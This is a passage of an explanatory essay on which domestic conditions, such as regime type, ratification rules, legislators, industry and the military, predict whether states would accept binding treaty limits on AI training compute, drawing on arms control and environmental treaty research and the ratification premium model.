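# Domestic conditions that predict whether a state will accept binding limits on AI

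## What is a binding AI limit, and who inside a state must agree to it?

A binding AI limit is a legal duty a state accepts to restrict artificial intelligence within its territory. It might cap the computing power that anyone there may use to build an AI system, or ban some class of models. Researchers and campaigners have published several draft treaties along these lines since 2023, mostly because they fear that very capable AI could escape human control or help someone commit mass murder. No government has accepted one. Whether any government would depends partly on its rivals and partly on people at home, including legislators who vote on treaties, companies that would lose business, generals who want the technology, and voters who can remove a leader. Political scientists have studied for decades how such people shaped agreements on weapons, sensitive exports and pollution. Their findings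 are the closest thing to evidence about how a state would treat a limit on AI.

Most of the drafts base their limits on compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers by processing huge quantities of data. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and the specialised chips that supply it are expensive, made by a handful of manufacturers and hard to hide in large numbers. Drafters disagree about where to set the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals whose lowest thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread. A threshold need not be a ceiling. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but developers who meet those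 duties may still build them.

### From negotiation to withdrawal

A state takes on a binding limit in steps, and it can stop at any of them. Negotiators agree on a text, and a leader or minister signs it. Signing signals that the state intends to join but does not yet make it a party. The state then ratifies the text, consenting to be bound through whatever procedure its constitution sets. Acceptance means this consent, not signature alone. American delegates signed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, but the Senate rejected it and the United States never joined.

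In many countries, ratifying a treaty does not by itself bind companies, because the treaty places its duties on states. The legislature or a ministry must turn those duties into rules for firms. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementation act in 1998 and the Commerce Department wrote accompanying regulations. After the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, Congress amended the Clean Air Act.

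Compliance is behaviour that matches the obligation once the state has accepted it. It does not necessarily mean that the treaty had an effect, because a country with no large data centres would comply with a cap on very large training runs without changing anything.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules, lets a state withdraw from a treaty on the treaty's own terms or with the consent of every party. A treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal usually doesn't allow it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) recommends that a compute agreement require four months' notice, because members would need time to respond if an outsider began building a data centre big enough to catch up, and the fastest such construction so far took about four months. Other drafters want a year. A short notice period makes joining less risky for a wary government,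 but it also gives the other members less assurance that the government will stay.

### What two drafts would demand

Scholefield and colleagues call their proposal a conditional treaty, because it stops a project only if the project fails a test. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models in Britain, Japan and elsewhere, would set a compute threshold and revise it over time. Any developer above the threshold would have to let a public body examine the model during development and give that body some access to the model's inner workings. If the institute judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause.

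Developers, who had mostly cooperated with testing by choice, would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. Cloud companies would have to check who their customers are and report how much compute each one uses. Regulators would gain the power to halt a project on which a company might have spent billions. The treaty would "ideally" cover military models too, and it would need both the United States and China as members.

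A much harsher draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that considers superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) an extinction risk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition under American and Chinese leadership that would:

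- ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP;
- allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only after the developer hands over its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve in writing;
- move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, into declared and inspected facilities within 120 days.

Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so an unmonitored cluster of that size would have to run continuously for roughly two years to reach the banned amount.

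Companies could also no longer search freely for better training methods. The drafters estimate that such methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year, so a fixed cap would constrain capability less and less. Each state would therefore have to outlaw some AI research and give an agency the power to punish violations.

The ban would also cover the armed forces, since it applies to governments as well as firms. States would register the location, type and quantity of chips in every covered cluster and update the list every 90 days. A state would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. Challenge inspections need a consensus of an executive council that at first consists only of the United States and China. As the text stands, either of them could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, but a smaller member could not.

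Members would also agree in advance not to treat a "measured" attack on illegal AI facilities as a provocation, and the draft lists sabotage and military strikes among the possible measures. A legislature would have to accept that along with the cap. A departing state would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

Political scientists define a treaty's depth as how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. This draft is very deep by that standard, because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for a cap below the current maximum.

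A senator who voted for either proposed treaty would be approving both a threshold and a procedure for changing it after ratification. Under the conditional treaty, safety institutes would revise the threshold. Under the American-Chinese draft, the head of a technical body could change it immediately in an emergency, but the change would need approval from both governments to last beyond thirty days.

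The drafts have much in common. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds on-site inspectors in seven of them, although only Scher and colleagues would gather the chips into monitored facilities. The comparison covers only technical feasibility, leaving out the legal, commercial and sovereignty concerns that a government would hear about from its own legislators, companies and officers.

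No treaty that caps compute or bans a class of models is in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international proposals as still "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage". The Council of Europe has a binding convention on AI and human rights, but it sets no such cap, and talks between Washington and Beijing have not produced one. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist. In September 2026 Andrea Miotti, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), was still calling for a ban that no government had adopted. A day later Anthony Aguirre, in *Statement* (2026), welcomed calls by leaders at the United Nations for pacing and coordination, and asked for practical solutions.

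### The two-level game

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), by the political scientist Robert Putnam, gives the standard account of how domestic politics affects international negotiations. It describes a leader playing at two tables at once, one with foreign counterparts and the other with legislators, agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers. A concession that makes sense at the foreign table may be ruinous at the domestic one, so the leader has to find a move that works at both.

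Putnam uses "ratification" to mean any domestic decision that an agreement needs to take effect, whether or not there is a formal vote. For example, labour unions that refuse to cooperate with an austerity plan have failed to ratify it. The idea also applies outside democracies. In 1930, the Japanese military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty. A state's win-set is the set of all agreements that would be ratified at home. Two states can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

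Large win-sets make a deal more likely but weaken a negotiator, because the other side knows the negotiator can concede more. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. Such a warning can help a negotiator resist concessions, unless it leads the other side to give up on a deal.

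Putnam also distinguished two ways a government can break a promise. In voluntary defection, it cheats because it benefits from doing so. In involuntary defection, it intends to keep its promise but fails to get the agreement approved at home. For example, American negotiators agreed during the Kennedy Round of trade talks to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress did not approve the change. Inspections can detect cheating, but they cannot stop a legislature from rejecting an agreement.

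Domestic division can sometimes help governments reach an international agreement. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, Japan promised to pursue faster growth, and the United States promised to free its oil prices. In each government, a minority already wanted the policy that other countries were asking for but could not get it adopted without the package deal.

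In 2002, the political scientist George Tsebelis described veto players as actors whose agreement is necessary before policy can change, such as a legislature or a coalition partner. The existing policy survives unless every veto player prefers the change or is indifferent to it, so change generally becomes harder as their number grows or their views move apart. Formal powers alone don't identify veto players, since the British monarch can in theory refuse a law but never does.

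### An invented negotiation

Suppose the United States and one other state are bargaining only over a cap on training compute, where a higher cap is looser. Assume for simplicity that no American senator would reject a cap for being too loose. The hundred senators can then be ranked by the strictest cap each would accept, starting with the one who would accept the strictest. A treaty needs two-thirds of the votes, so if everyone votes, it passes only if the 67th senator in the ranking accepts the cap.

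That senator will accept only caps of 10²⁷ FLOP or higher, and the other state will accept anything from 10²⁶ to 5×10²⁷. A deal is therefore possible at any cap between 10²⁷ and 5×10²⁷. The table changes one thing at a time from that starting point.

| Change | Strictest cap the US could ratify | Caps the other state accepts | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ to 5×10²⁷ | 10²⁷ to 5×10²⁷ |
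| The 67th senator insists on at least 10²⁸ | 10²⁸ | 10²⁶ to 5×10²⁷ | None |
| A simple majority is enough, and the 51st senator accepts 3×10²⁶ | 3×10²⁶ | 10²⁶ to 5×10²⁷ | 3×10²⁶ to 5×10²⁷ |
| The other state's army gains a veto and refuses anything below 2×10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | 2×10²⁷ to 5×10²⁷ | 2×10²⁷ to 5×10²⁷ |

If the Senate needs only a simple majority, the loosest possible deal is about 17 times the strictest one, up from 5 times under the two-thirds rule, even though no senator has changed their mind. If the other state wanted a strict cap, it would gain from the simple-majority rule, because the two-thirds rule had blocked every cap below 10²⁷. An extra veto player, such as the army, can shrink the range of possible deals without any change in the American position.

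In the second case, where no deal is possible, a president might try to change the 67th senator's position. *Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* (2018) examines presidents with a dovish reputation, who struggle to persuade others that arms reductions are safe but can overcome this by winning the endorsement of well-informed legislators. In return, they often have to accept more arms spending outside the treaty, known as a ratification premium. If such a premium lowered the strictest cap the senator would accept from 10²⁸ to 4×10²⁷, a narrow deal would become possible again. But the 10²⁴ cap in the American-Chinese draft is ten thousand times stricter than the senator's original limit and a hundred times stricter than the other state's own limit.

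Real negotiations cover many terms at once, and negotiators can only guess at the win-sets, so they may bring home a treaty that is bound to fail. Some opponents may also find a treaty too weak while others find it too strong, as happened with Versailles. Putnam conceded that "metaphors are not theories". In *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, Milne (2011) uses archives from those talks to challenge the theory. Roesch, in *The Six-Party Talks*, finds Putnam's account of ratification underdeveloped and assumes instead that every government answers to some domestic group, which varies by country and over time. This assumption is helpful for dictatorships, where the people who must agree may be a few party leaders or generals.

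### Where the evidence comes from

No state has ratified a compute cap, so any claim about who would accept one is an inference from other agreements, mainly from research on arms control, export control and environmental treaties. Arms control is the closest match on security, because rivals give up something their armed forces want and then have to check on each other. Under export control, governments stop their own firms from selling sensitive goods abroad, and several draft AI agreements would need them to do the same for chips. Environmental treaties regulate private industry extensively, as a compute cap would.

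Four conditions inside the state recur in this research. Regime type might matter because voters can punish a leader who breaks a popular treaty, while a dictator who dominates the party, the army and the state has fewer people to persuade or fear. Ratification rules decide whose vote is pivotal, as the 67th senator's was. Industrial structure means how many firms a limit affects, how much they depend on the restricted activity and whether they have a substitute to sell. Putnam expected the groups with the most at stake to have special influence over ratification, and under a compute cap a few AI developers would have a great deal at stake. Civil-military relations determine whether officers can block a limit that elected or party leaders want. Officers would have reason to try if the limit required the army to tell a rival's inspectors where its AI chips are.

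## Does regime type predict acceptance, once threats and foreign pressure are counted?

Across 171 countries between 1975 and 2016, democracies had ratified an average of about ten of the 19 arms control treaties open to every state, and autocracies about six. Democracy might make governments more willing to bind themselves. But many democracies are also rich, have few enemies and have neighbours that ratify most treaties, and these conditions might explain the gap instead. If so, a state's regime type would be a poor guide to whether it would accept a limit on AI.

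Political scientists have several reasons to expect that democracy itself matters. Voters can remove a leader who breaks a popular promise, so other governments have more reason to believe the promise and to offer something in return. Democratic governments are also used to obeying courts and settling disputes without force, and they may bring those habits to treaties. Their citizens can also campaign for limits. Risse (2022), in *External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control*, reviews a study by Knopf, who found that the United States was more willing to enter arms talks with the Soviet Union when there was more protest against nuclear weapons.

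But a treaty's opponents can campaign as well. The American gun lobby has pushed Washington away from arms control, and a Republican-led Congress kept the United States out of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international weapons sales, although the Democratic administration of the time supported it. Democracies also tend to have more actors who can block a policy change than dictatorships do. And voters may want the weapon. Way and Weeks (2012) point out in *Making it Personal* that nuclear weapons have often been popular with the public in India, Pakistan and France, and cite Matthew Kroenig's finding that democracies were more likely to seek them.

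### How large is the democratic advantage?

*State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons* (Karlas 2023) studies three treaties: the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Of the 197 states that could join, 125 had ratified the first, 164 the mine ban and 110 the cluster munitions ban. Karlas used survival analysis, which follows each state from the time a treaty opens until the state ratifies it, and estimates what raises or lowers the chance of ratification. This method distinguishes a state that joined after one year from one that joined after twenty, which a simple count of members would not.

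Karlas argues that democracies are more likely to ratify the three conventional weapons treaties, as are states in regions where most others have already ratified, while an insecure environment delays or prevents ratification. Karlas's *Multilateral arms control* uses the same method to make a similar argument about eight universal arms control treaties and 205 states between 1963 and 2018. In both papers, the pattern also depends on how much a treaty would weaken a state's security. Many of the states that have not joined the three conventional weapons treaties own the weapons those treaties cover.

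A democracy that has no cluster bombs gives up almost nothing by banning them. *Determinants of International Arms Control Ratification* (Brender 2018), which covered 186 countries from 1975 to 2010, also found that democracies ratify more arms control agreements. But its results suggest that states ratify most often when they have to give up little to comply. A strict compute cap would require most democracies to give up little, but the United States would have to give up a great deal.

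The pattern is similar for environmental treaties. Neumayer (2002), in *Do Democracies Exhibit Stronger International Environmental Commitment?*, found strong evidence that democracies sign and ratify more multilateral environmental agreements and take part in more intergovernmental environmental organisations. Neumayer used several such indicators because commitment can't be observed directly.

Ratification counts are also a weak measure of what governments want, because they cover only existing treaties and depend partly on each country's ratification procedure. Risse therefore turned to votes in the United Nations General Assembly. Risse coded whether each of 1,178 arms control resolutions adopted after the Cold War would strengthen or weaken arms control, checked whether something else was likely to drive the voting, and then scored each state's vote. The method covers nearly every country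 over many years, but the resolutions are not binding, so it measures a government's stated position rather than its acceptance of a limit.

Using votes from 1994 to 2016, Risse found a robust link between liberal democracy and support for conventional arms control, as described in Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on democracy and state support for arms control*. Risse found no overall link for nuclear arms control, but democracies were more favourable to nuclear initiatives from other democracies and less favourable to those from non-democracies. Risse argues that democracies trust selectively when the weapons are nuclear.

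It is unclear whether governments would treat an AI limit more like a mine ban or a nuclear treaty. A cap on the largest training runs looks closer to the nuclear case, because few states have the capability and a hidden breach could be dangerous. If so, democracies would care who proposed it. The strict draft by Scher and colleagues puts the United States and China jointly in charge, so it would have one democratic and one non-democratic sponsor.

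The democratic advantage is also small compared with some other differences between states. The table below uses a regression from Risse's dissertation of 135,868 votes by 169 countries. A change of 0.005 in the support score equals moving one step, from yes to abstain or from abstain to no, on one resolution in a hundred. The last column converts the other estimates the same way.

| Characteristic of the state | Estimated change in support | Equivalent change per 100 resolutions |
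|---|---|---|
| One point higher on the democracy scale | +0.010 | 2 friendlier votes |
| Member of NATO | −0.012 | About 2 less friendly votes |
| Civil war on its territory | −0.005 | 1 less friendly vote |
| Has nuclear weapons | −0.057 | About 11 less friendly votes |
| Rivalry with another state | −0.001 | Indistinguishable from zero |

Most of these resolutions pass by large majorities, so small shifts in support matter more than they appear to. A change of 0.005 moves a country five or six places in the ranking of supporters. Even so, the estimate for having nuclear weapons is almost six times as large as the estimate for one more point of democracy, and has the opposite sign. NATO membership is enough to cancel out one point of democracy.

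### Differences within democracies and within dictatorships

Democracies vary in how readily they make international agreements. *Domestic institutions and the ratification of international agreements* (2017) compares 99 democracies between 1975 and 2010. Those with majoritarian elections, where whoever gets the most votes wins the seat and smaller parties often get nothing, were less likely to conclude such agreements.

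Legal tradition may matter too. In common-law countries, judges build up the law case by case, but a treaty is a finished text that a government cannot easily adapt, and the government can't be sure how independent judges will apply it. Civil-law countries such as France and Germany already work from written codes. In the panel of 171 countries, civil-law countries ratified about nine percent more arms control treaties than common-law countries, a difference of roughly two treaties.

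This result is fairly fragile. The difference appears only when countries with Islamic or mixed legal systems are categorized separately, not under a simple division into common and civil law, and then only at the 90 percent confidence level. It is wider among democracies than among autocracies, where the ruling elite's interests shape law more than tradition does. Countries with a socialist legal tradition ratified fewer treaties than either the civil-law or the common-law countries.

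Differences among dictatorships are larger than the difference between democracies and dictatorships, but for years researchers overlooked them and wrongly concluded that regime type makes no difference. Suppose that 2 percent of democracies seek nuclear weapons, along with 1 percent of dictatorships run by a party and 7 percent of dictatorships dominated by one leader. If there are five party-run dictatorships for every one-leader dictatorship, the average for all dictatorships is also 2 percent, and a comparison of only democracies with dictatorships would find no difference.

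Way and Weeks argue that something like this happened in research on nuclear proliferation. Many studies, including two that Way co-wrote, had found that regime type had little or no effect on whether a state pursued nuclear weapons. In the 2012 draft of an article they published in 2014, Way and Weeks separated out dictatorships dominated by one leader, which they call personalist regimes. For most of the period from 1946 to 2009, they measured personalism with eight questions, including whether high office depended on the leader's favour, whether country specialists saw the politburo as a rubber stamp, and whether the leader personally controlled the security forces.

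Researchers disagree about when some nuclear programmes began and ended, so Way and Weeks ran their analysis on two lists of dates. On the first list, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 7 percent of their years, against about 2.1 percent for all other regimes. On the second, the figures were 5.4 and 2.7 percent. One of their models also accounted for land borders, national capabilities and income, and left out countries with very small economies. In that model, the odds that a personalist regime was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year were 4.95 times those for other regimes on the first list and 6.11 times on the second.

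Earlier studies usually controlled for a state's history of conflict. Way and Weeks argue that this could hide part of personalist rule's effect on nuclear pursuit, because there is evidence that personalist rule itself leads to more conflict. They compare the mistake to estimating how education affects earnings while holding occupation constant, even though education helps determine occupation. They instead measured danger mainly by the number of a state's land borders, which a dictator is unlikely to have affected. When they also tried the conventional conflict measures, the link between personalism and nuclear pursuit remained.

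A more serious objection is that personalist regimes may spend more years pursuing nuclear weapons only because they are bad at building them. Libya tried from 1970 to 2003 without success, and each of those years adds to the personalist total. Way and Weeks therefore also estimated the risk of starting a programme, which does not depend on how long the programme lasts. In their basic model, using the first list of dates, the risk was 2.49 times as high for personalist regimes. But the two lists contain only 17 and 15 starts, and not every version of this estimate is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The evidence is stronger that personalist regimes spend more time pursuing nuclear weapons than that they start programmes more often.

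Way and Weeks give two main reasons for the pattern. A dictator who fears a coup has reason to keep the army weak, but a weak army leaves the regime open to foreign intervention. Nuclear weapons can protect the regime with less risk of a coup, because scientists build them and are less likely than generals to overthrow the leader. Such a dictator also has few colleagues who can object to the expense or the sanctions that follow.

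These regimes were seeking a weapon, which is different from refusing a treaty. Still, a leader who wants the weapon and can ignore the consequences of pursuing it seems unlikely to accept limits. But a leader who has to persuade few people can also reverse course quickly, as Muammar Gaddafi did when Libya gave up its programme in 2003. By this reasoning, personalist regimes would be less likely on average to accept an AI limit, though it could take only one leader's change of mind for such a regime to accept.

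### Threats, pressure and other states' choices

Domestic politics is only one explanation of why states join treaties that restrict their weapons. In *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, Herzog (2025) sorts the research on nuclear treaties into five camps, which emphasize national security, international pressure, global norms, domestic politics, and benefits that depend on joining. Herzog thinks that several causes usually work together and that existing research is not yet enough to decide between the camps.

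Colin Gray, a strategist in the national security camp, argued that rivals who feel threatened will reject limits, so arms control is possible only when nobody needs it. He described this as an "arms control paradox". If he were right, regime type would hardly affect whether the United States and China accept limits.

Risse (2024), in *External threats and state support for arms control*, tested the idea with the UN votes. States in rivalries or military disputes were no less supportive of arms control than other states. To distinguish the absence of a meaningful effect from a lack of data, Risse decided in advance that a drop of 0.005 would count as meaningful. The 90 percent confidence interval for rivalry ran from −0.004 to 0.002, which excludes a drop of that size. Risse suggests that threats may have nothing to do with support for arms control, or that they may increase both its drawbacks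 and its benefits, since a treaty also restrains the rival, and the two effects may cancel out.

Karlas's work and earlier research on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty give threats a larger role. The earlier research linked military disputes to a lower chance of ratification. The studies differ in the weapons they cover, how they measure danger, and the outcomes they explain. A government risks little by voting for a resolution, even if its rival later cheats, but it risks much more by ratifying a treaty and then giving up weapons. The null result for UN votes is therefore weak evidence that threats would not stop a state from accepting a binding AI limit.

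A more detailed analysis, Risse's (2025) *Interstate rivalry, major power status, and state support for arms control*, separated major powers from other states and did find an effect for weaker states with a major-power rival. The dissertation counts seven major powers in this period: the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. In the dissertation's version of the analysis, these weaker states had support scores about 0.010 lower, equivalent to voting less favourably on two resolutions in every hundred. Risse's explanation is that major powers can shape an agreement so that it restricts their rivals more than themselves. The inspection rules in the draft by Scher and colleagues favour the United States and China, which would give weaker states grounds to suspect this.

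Major powers with weaker rivals supported arms control more often, by roughly seven votes per hundred resolutions. In *Civil war and state support for conventional arms control*, Risse (2025) reports that governments fighting civil wars are also more favourable to conventional arms control, and argues that states design these measures mainly to restrict rebels. Both results suggest that governments most favour limits that mainly restrict others.

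Foreign pressure moves some governments. Syria, which was not a democracy, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention mainly to avoid an American military intervention, according to research that Risse reviews. But Kaplow (2022) argues in *Membership* that American pressure does not explain changes in the nuclear nonproliferation regime's membership over time well, and that states' beliefs about whether the regime works explain them better. Kaplow measures those beliefs by the number of members, the strength of verification, the effectiveness of enforcement and the history of cooperation. An AI treaty would start with almost no members and no record of enforcement or cooperation, so early joiners would have to rely mostly on its verification rules.

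States are also influenced by what other states do. Risse reviews a study of the mine ban in which states became more committed as the number of signatories grew, while past use of mines reduced commitment. Karlas makes a similar point about regions, but doubts that global norms alone can explain who ratifies. The same campaign against landmines reached every government, yet some ratified quickly and others never did.

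*A Comparison of International and Domestic Sources of Global Governance Dynamics* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2010) examined how international and domestic factors affected whether 180 countries ratified 255 environmental treaties. A country's links with the international system had a stronger and more positive influence on ratification than domestic factors such as income and democracy. The exception was integration into the world economy, which made countries less cooperative.

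Bernauer and colleagues connect their result to Galton's problem, named after Francis Galton, who warned in 1889 that societies may resemble one another because they borrowed from one another. Suppose Denmark ratifies a treaty because Sweden and Germany already have. A researcher who considers only conditions inside Denmark may wrongly conclude that it ratified because it is a democracy. The problem is serious in this field because democracies are concentrated in a few regions and tend to belong to the same organisations. Neumayer's finding that democracies ratify more environmental treaties can be correct even if the influence of neighbours and partners accounts for much of the difference.

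Domestic explanations do better at the later stage of ratification. Across 52 post-Cold War multilateral treaties, states that had taken part in the negotiations were more likely to sign but no quicker to ratify, and domestic factors mattered more for prompt ratification than international ties did. International ties may therefore persuade a government to sign without winning over its legislature or ministries. But in the larger sample, of environmental treaties, international factors mattered more for ratification as well.

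Studies that control for other influences still find that democracy has some effect. Karlas finds one in addition to the effects of peers and threats, and Risse's estimate holds after accounting for wealth, trade, alliances and rivalries. For treaties that demand little of their members, there is good reason to expect a democracy to join somewhat sooner than an autocracy in similar circumstances. The evidence is much thinner for treaties that would require a powerful state to give up something important.

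### The United States and China in these averages

The United States and China are two of the 160 or more countries in each of these studies, so the average results mostly describe small and middle-sized states. Most of these states have no nuclear weapons and little to lose from a typical arms control treaty. The United States and China would lose more from a limit on frontier AI than almost any other country.

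The two also share characteristics that matter more in Risse's regression than the one on which they differ. If two nuclear-armed states are one point apart on the democracy scale and only the more democratic one belongs to NATO, the estimates in the table add up to −0.059 for the NATO member and −0.057 for the other. Leaving aside the regression's other variables, the predicted difference is less than one vote in a hundred resolutions.

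The United States and Russia both opposed a recent UN resolution on AI, though a forecast from regime type alone would have put them on opposite sides. In November 2025, a General Assembly committee approved the resolution, which demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Klare (2025) reports the two countries' opposition in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution was not binding, and a country that voted against it could still accept other limits.

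The research on rivalry also cannot settle how the United States and China affect each other. Among major powers, Risse found that having another major power as a rival had no significant effect on support for arms control. The estimate leaned, if anything, towards more support, and it is not evidence for Gray's view that rivals always refuse limits. But it rests on only seven states and is too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

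Finer categories help a little more than "democracy" and "autocracy". The United States has majoritarian elections and a common-law system. Among democracies, both are associated with fewer agreements. China's legal system mixes civil law with socialist principles, and socialist legal systems are also associated with fewer ratifications. Way and Weeks classify Mao Zedong as a personalist ruler but not Jiang Zemin, although the same party governed China under both. A forecast for China would need current answers to their questions about who controls appointments, the politburo and the security forces.

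Regime type may be a better predictor of where a treaty would get stuck than of whether it would. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, examined the gap between signing and ratifying 128 arms control agreements. The gap had no statistically significant relationship with the strength of verification, the presence of compliance and dispute mechanisms, or whether the treaty was bilateral or multilateral. They conclude from earlier literature and individual cases that domestic politics probably explains the gap. In the United States the obstacle is often the Senate, and in China it is more often strategic calculation and bargaining among the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. They acknowledge that a null result on treaty design does not prove that domestic politics is the cause.

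Domestic politics can also affect the timing of an agreement in ways that have little to do with regime type. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when one side's domestic politics is in flux, for example after a change of leader or during public unrest. If a state is sure that its rival will cheat, it won't sign an agreement. Political upheaval in the rival makes it less sure, even if the upheaval doesn't bring a friendlier government to power, and a deal with strong monitoring may then seem worth the risk.

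Vaynman illustrates this with the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. That September, Ronald Reagan's advisers argued about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out how Reagan's falling popularity and the Republican losses in the 1986 elections would affect American policy. The two governments signed in December, and Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped. One case can't establish that, and states also reach agreements when their politics are stable. But if the United States and China each expect the other to cheat on an AI limit, Vaynman's argument implies that a leadership change or political crisis in either country could make a deal more likely, provided the deal included intrusive inspections.

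## What gets a signed treaty ratified?

An American president who has signed a treaty still has to win over the Senate, where most members know far less than the president about whether the other side will keep its word. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) models this problem. It starts from the saying that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that a president with a long record of anti-communism could befriend a communist government without looking weak. The model explains why doves, who favour cooperation and lower military spending, usually face a higher ratification premium (the concessions needed to win Senate approval) than hawks, who favour confrontation.

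### Why senators discount a dove's word

The model has three main actors. The president and the endorser, a legislator who specialises in defence, both know whether the rival will comply with the treaty. The pivotal legislator, whose vote decides ratification, has only a rough idea of how likely that is. The president signs a treaty, the endorser decides whether to back it, and then the pivotal legislator votes.

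The same formula describes what each of them wants:

U = (1 − m) + g·m/(m + f)

Here m is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military, f is the rival's share, and g is how hawkish the person is. The first term is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's portion of whatever the two states are competing over, which grows with its share of their combined military effort and matters more to people with a higher g. Maximizing over m gives each person's preferred military share, √(g·f) − f.

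Suppose the rival's effort is 0.16. A dove with g = 0.49 would then want their own country's effort to be 0.12, and a hawk with g = 2.25 would want 0.44. If the country's current effort is 0.24, the dove wants to halve it even if the rival cuts nothing. This dove is more extreme than Kreps and colleagues allow in their appendix, where g must be more than four times f, or 0.64 here. That condition excludes people who would want their country to do more when the rival does less. A dove with g = 0.81 meets the condition and would also cut alone, but only from 0.24 to 0.20.

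Suppose the rival will sign only if the country cuts its effort to 0.10, and promises to cut its own to 0.09 in return. If the rival cheats, its effort stays at 0.16. The table applies the formula to these invented numbers. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Person | g | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president | 0.49 | 1.054 | 1.158 | 1.088 |
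| Pivotal legislator | 1.00 | 1.360 | 1.426 | 1.285 |
| Hawkish president | 1.44 | 1.624 | 1.658 | 1.454 |
| Endorser | 2.25 | 2.110 | 2.084 | 1.765 |

The hawkish president gains from the treaty only if the rival complies, so a legislator who sees that president sign can infer that the treaty is safe. The dovish president gains whether or not the rival complies, so the legislator learns nothing about compliance from the signature and must rely on the original odds. With these numbers, the legislator should vote yes only if the chance of compliance is above about 53 percent. A legislator who thinks the odds are even would reject the dove's treaty and approve the same treaty from the hawk.

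The endorser can fix this. In the example, the endorser slightly dislikes the treaty even if the rival complies, and would need a concession worth about 0.026 to support it. If the rival is going to cheat, the endorser would need about 0.345. The dovish president would make the smaller concession but not the larger one. So if the endorser supports the treaty in return for a small concession, the pivotal legislator can conclude that the treaty is safe, even though everyone knows about the deal.

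The president bargains with the expert endorser rather than directly with the pivotal legislator because the legislator is uninformed and would want an offer too large for a president hiding bad news to match. The endorser already knows the truth and does not need such an offer.

Kreps and colleagues expect the premium for a hawk's support to take the form of arms spending, because a hawk who accepted a new bridge for their home state would not be very convincing on national security. This spending offsets part of the treaty's cuts, so total military effort falls by less than the headline numbers.

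Partisanship increases the concessions a president must make to get a treaty ratified. An opposition senator who benefits from denying the president a victory behaves just like a more hawkish senator without that motive, and an observer usually can't tell them apart. As the parties move apart, Democratic presidents should face demands for larger concessions, achieve smaller cuts and have more reason to avoid the Senate altogether.

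The model's weakest assumption is that the rival does not react. It might object if the president wins support for a treaty by building other weapons. Kreps and colleagues report that Moscow does not seem to have objected to the increases that Jimmy Carter and Barack Obama offered. But an AI treaty might be different. If the president won over hawks by promising more military AI below the compute threshold, the rival could reasonably question what it had gained from the cap.

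### Two Republican treaties and two Democratic ones

Kreps and colleagues test the argument on two pairs of nuclear agreements with Moscow. Each pair has one Republican and one Democratic president.

| Agreement | President | Senate outcome | Main price at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon | 88–2 | Weapons programmes Nixon wanted anyway |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | Withdrawn without a vote | Defence budget growth of about 4 percent |
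| SORT, 2002 | Bush | 95–0 | Very little |
| New START, 2010 | Obama | 71–26 | $85 billion over ten years for nuclear modernization |

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced SALT I, which combined a treaty limiting missile defences with a five-year interim agreement on long-range missiles. Richard Nixon agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber after the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defence secretary asked for more modernization. But Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later said these were things the administration was "determined to do anyway". The Democratic hawk Henry Jackson, whose opposition could have been damaging, settled for an amendment demanding equal limits in the next agreement.

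Carter was in a much weaker position. He had cancelled the B-1 and spoken in his inaugural address about eliminating nuclear weapons. After the 1978 elections, an aide calculated that the White House had to win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators. Jackson compared SALT II to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. The Republican leader Howard Baker, who wanted to run for president, also opposed the treaty.

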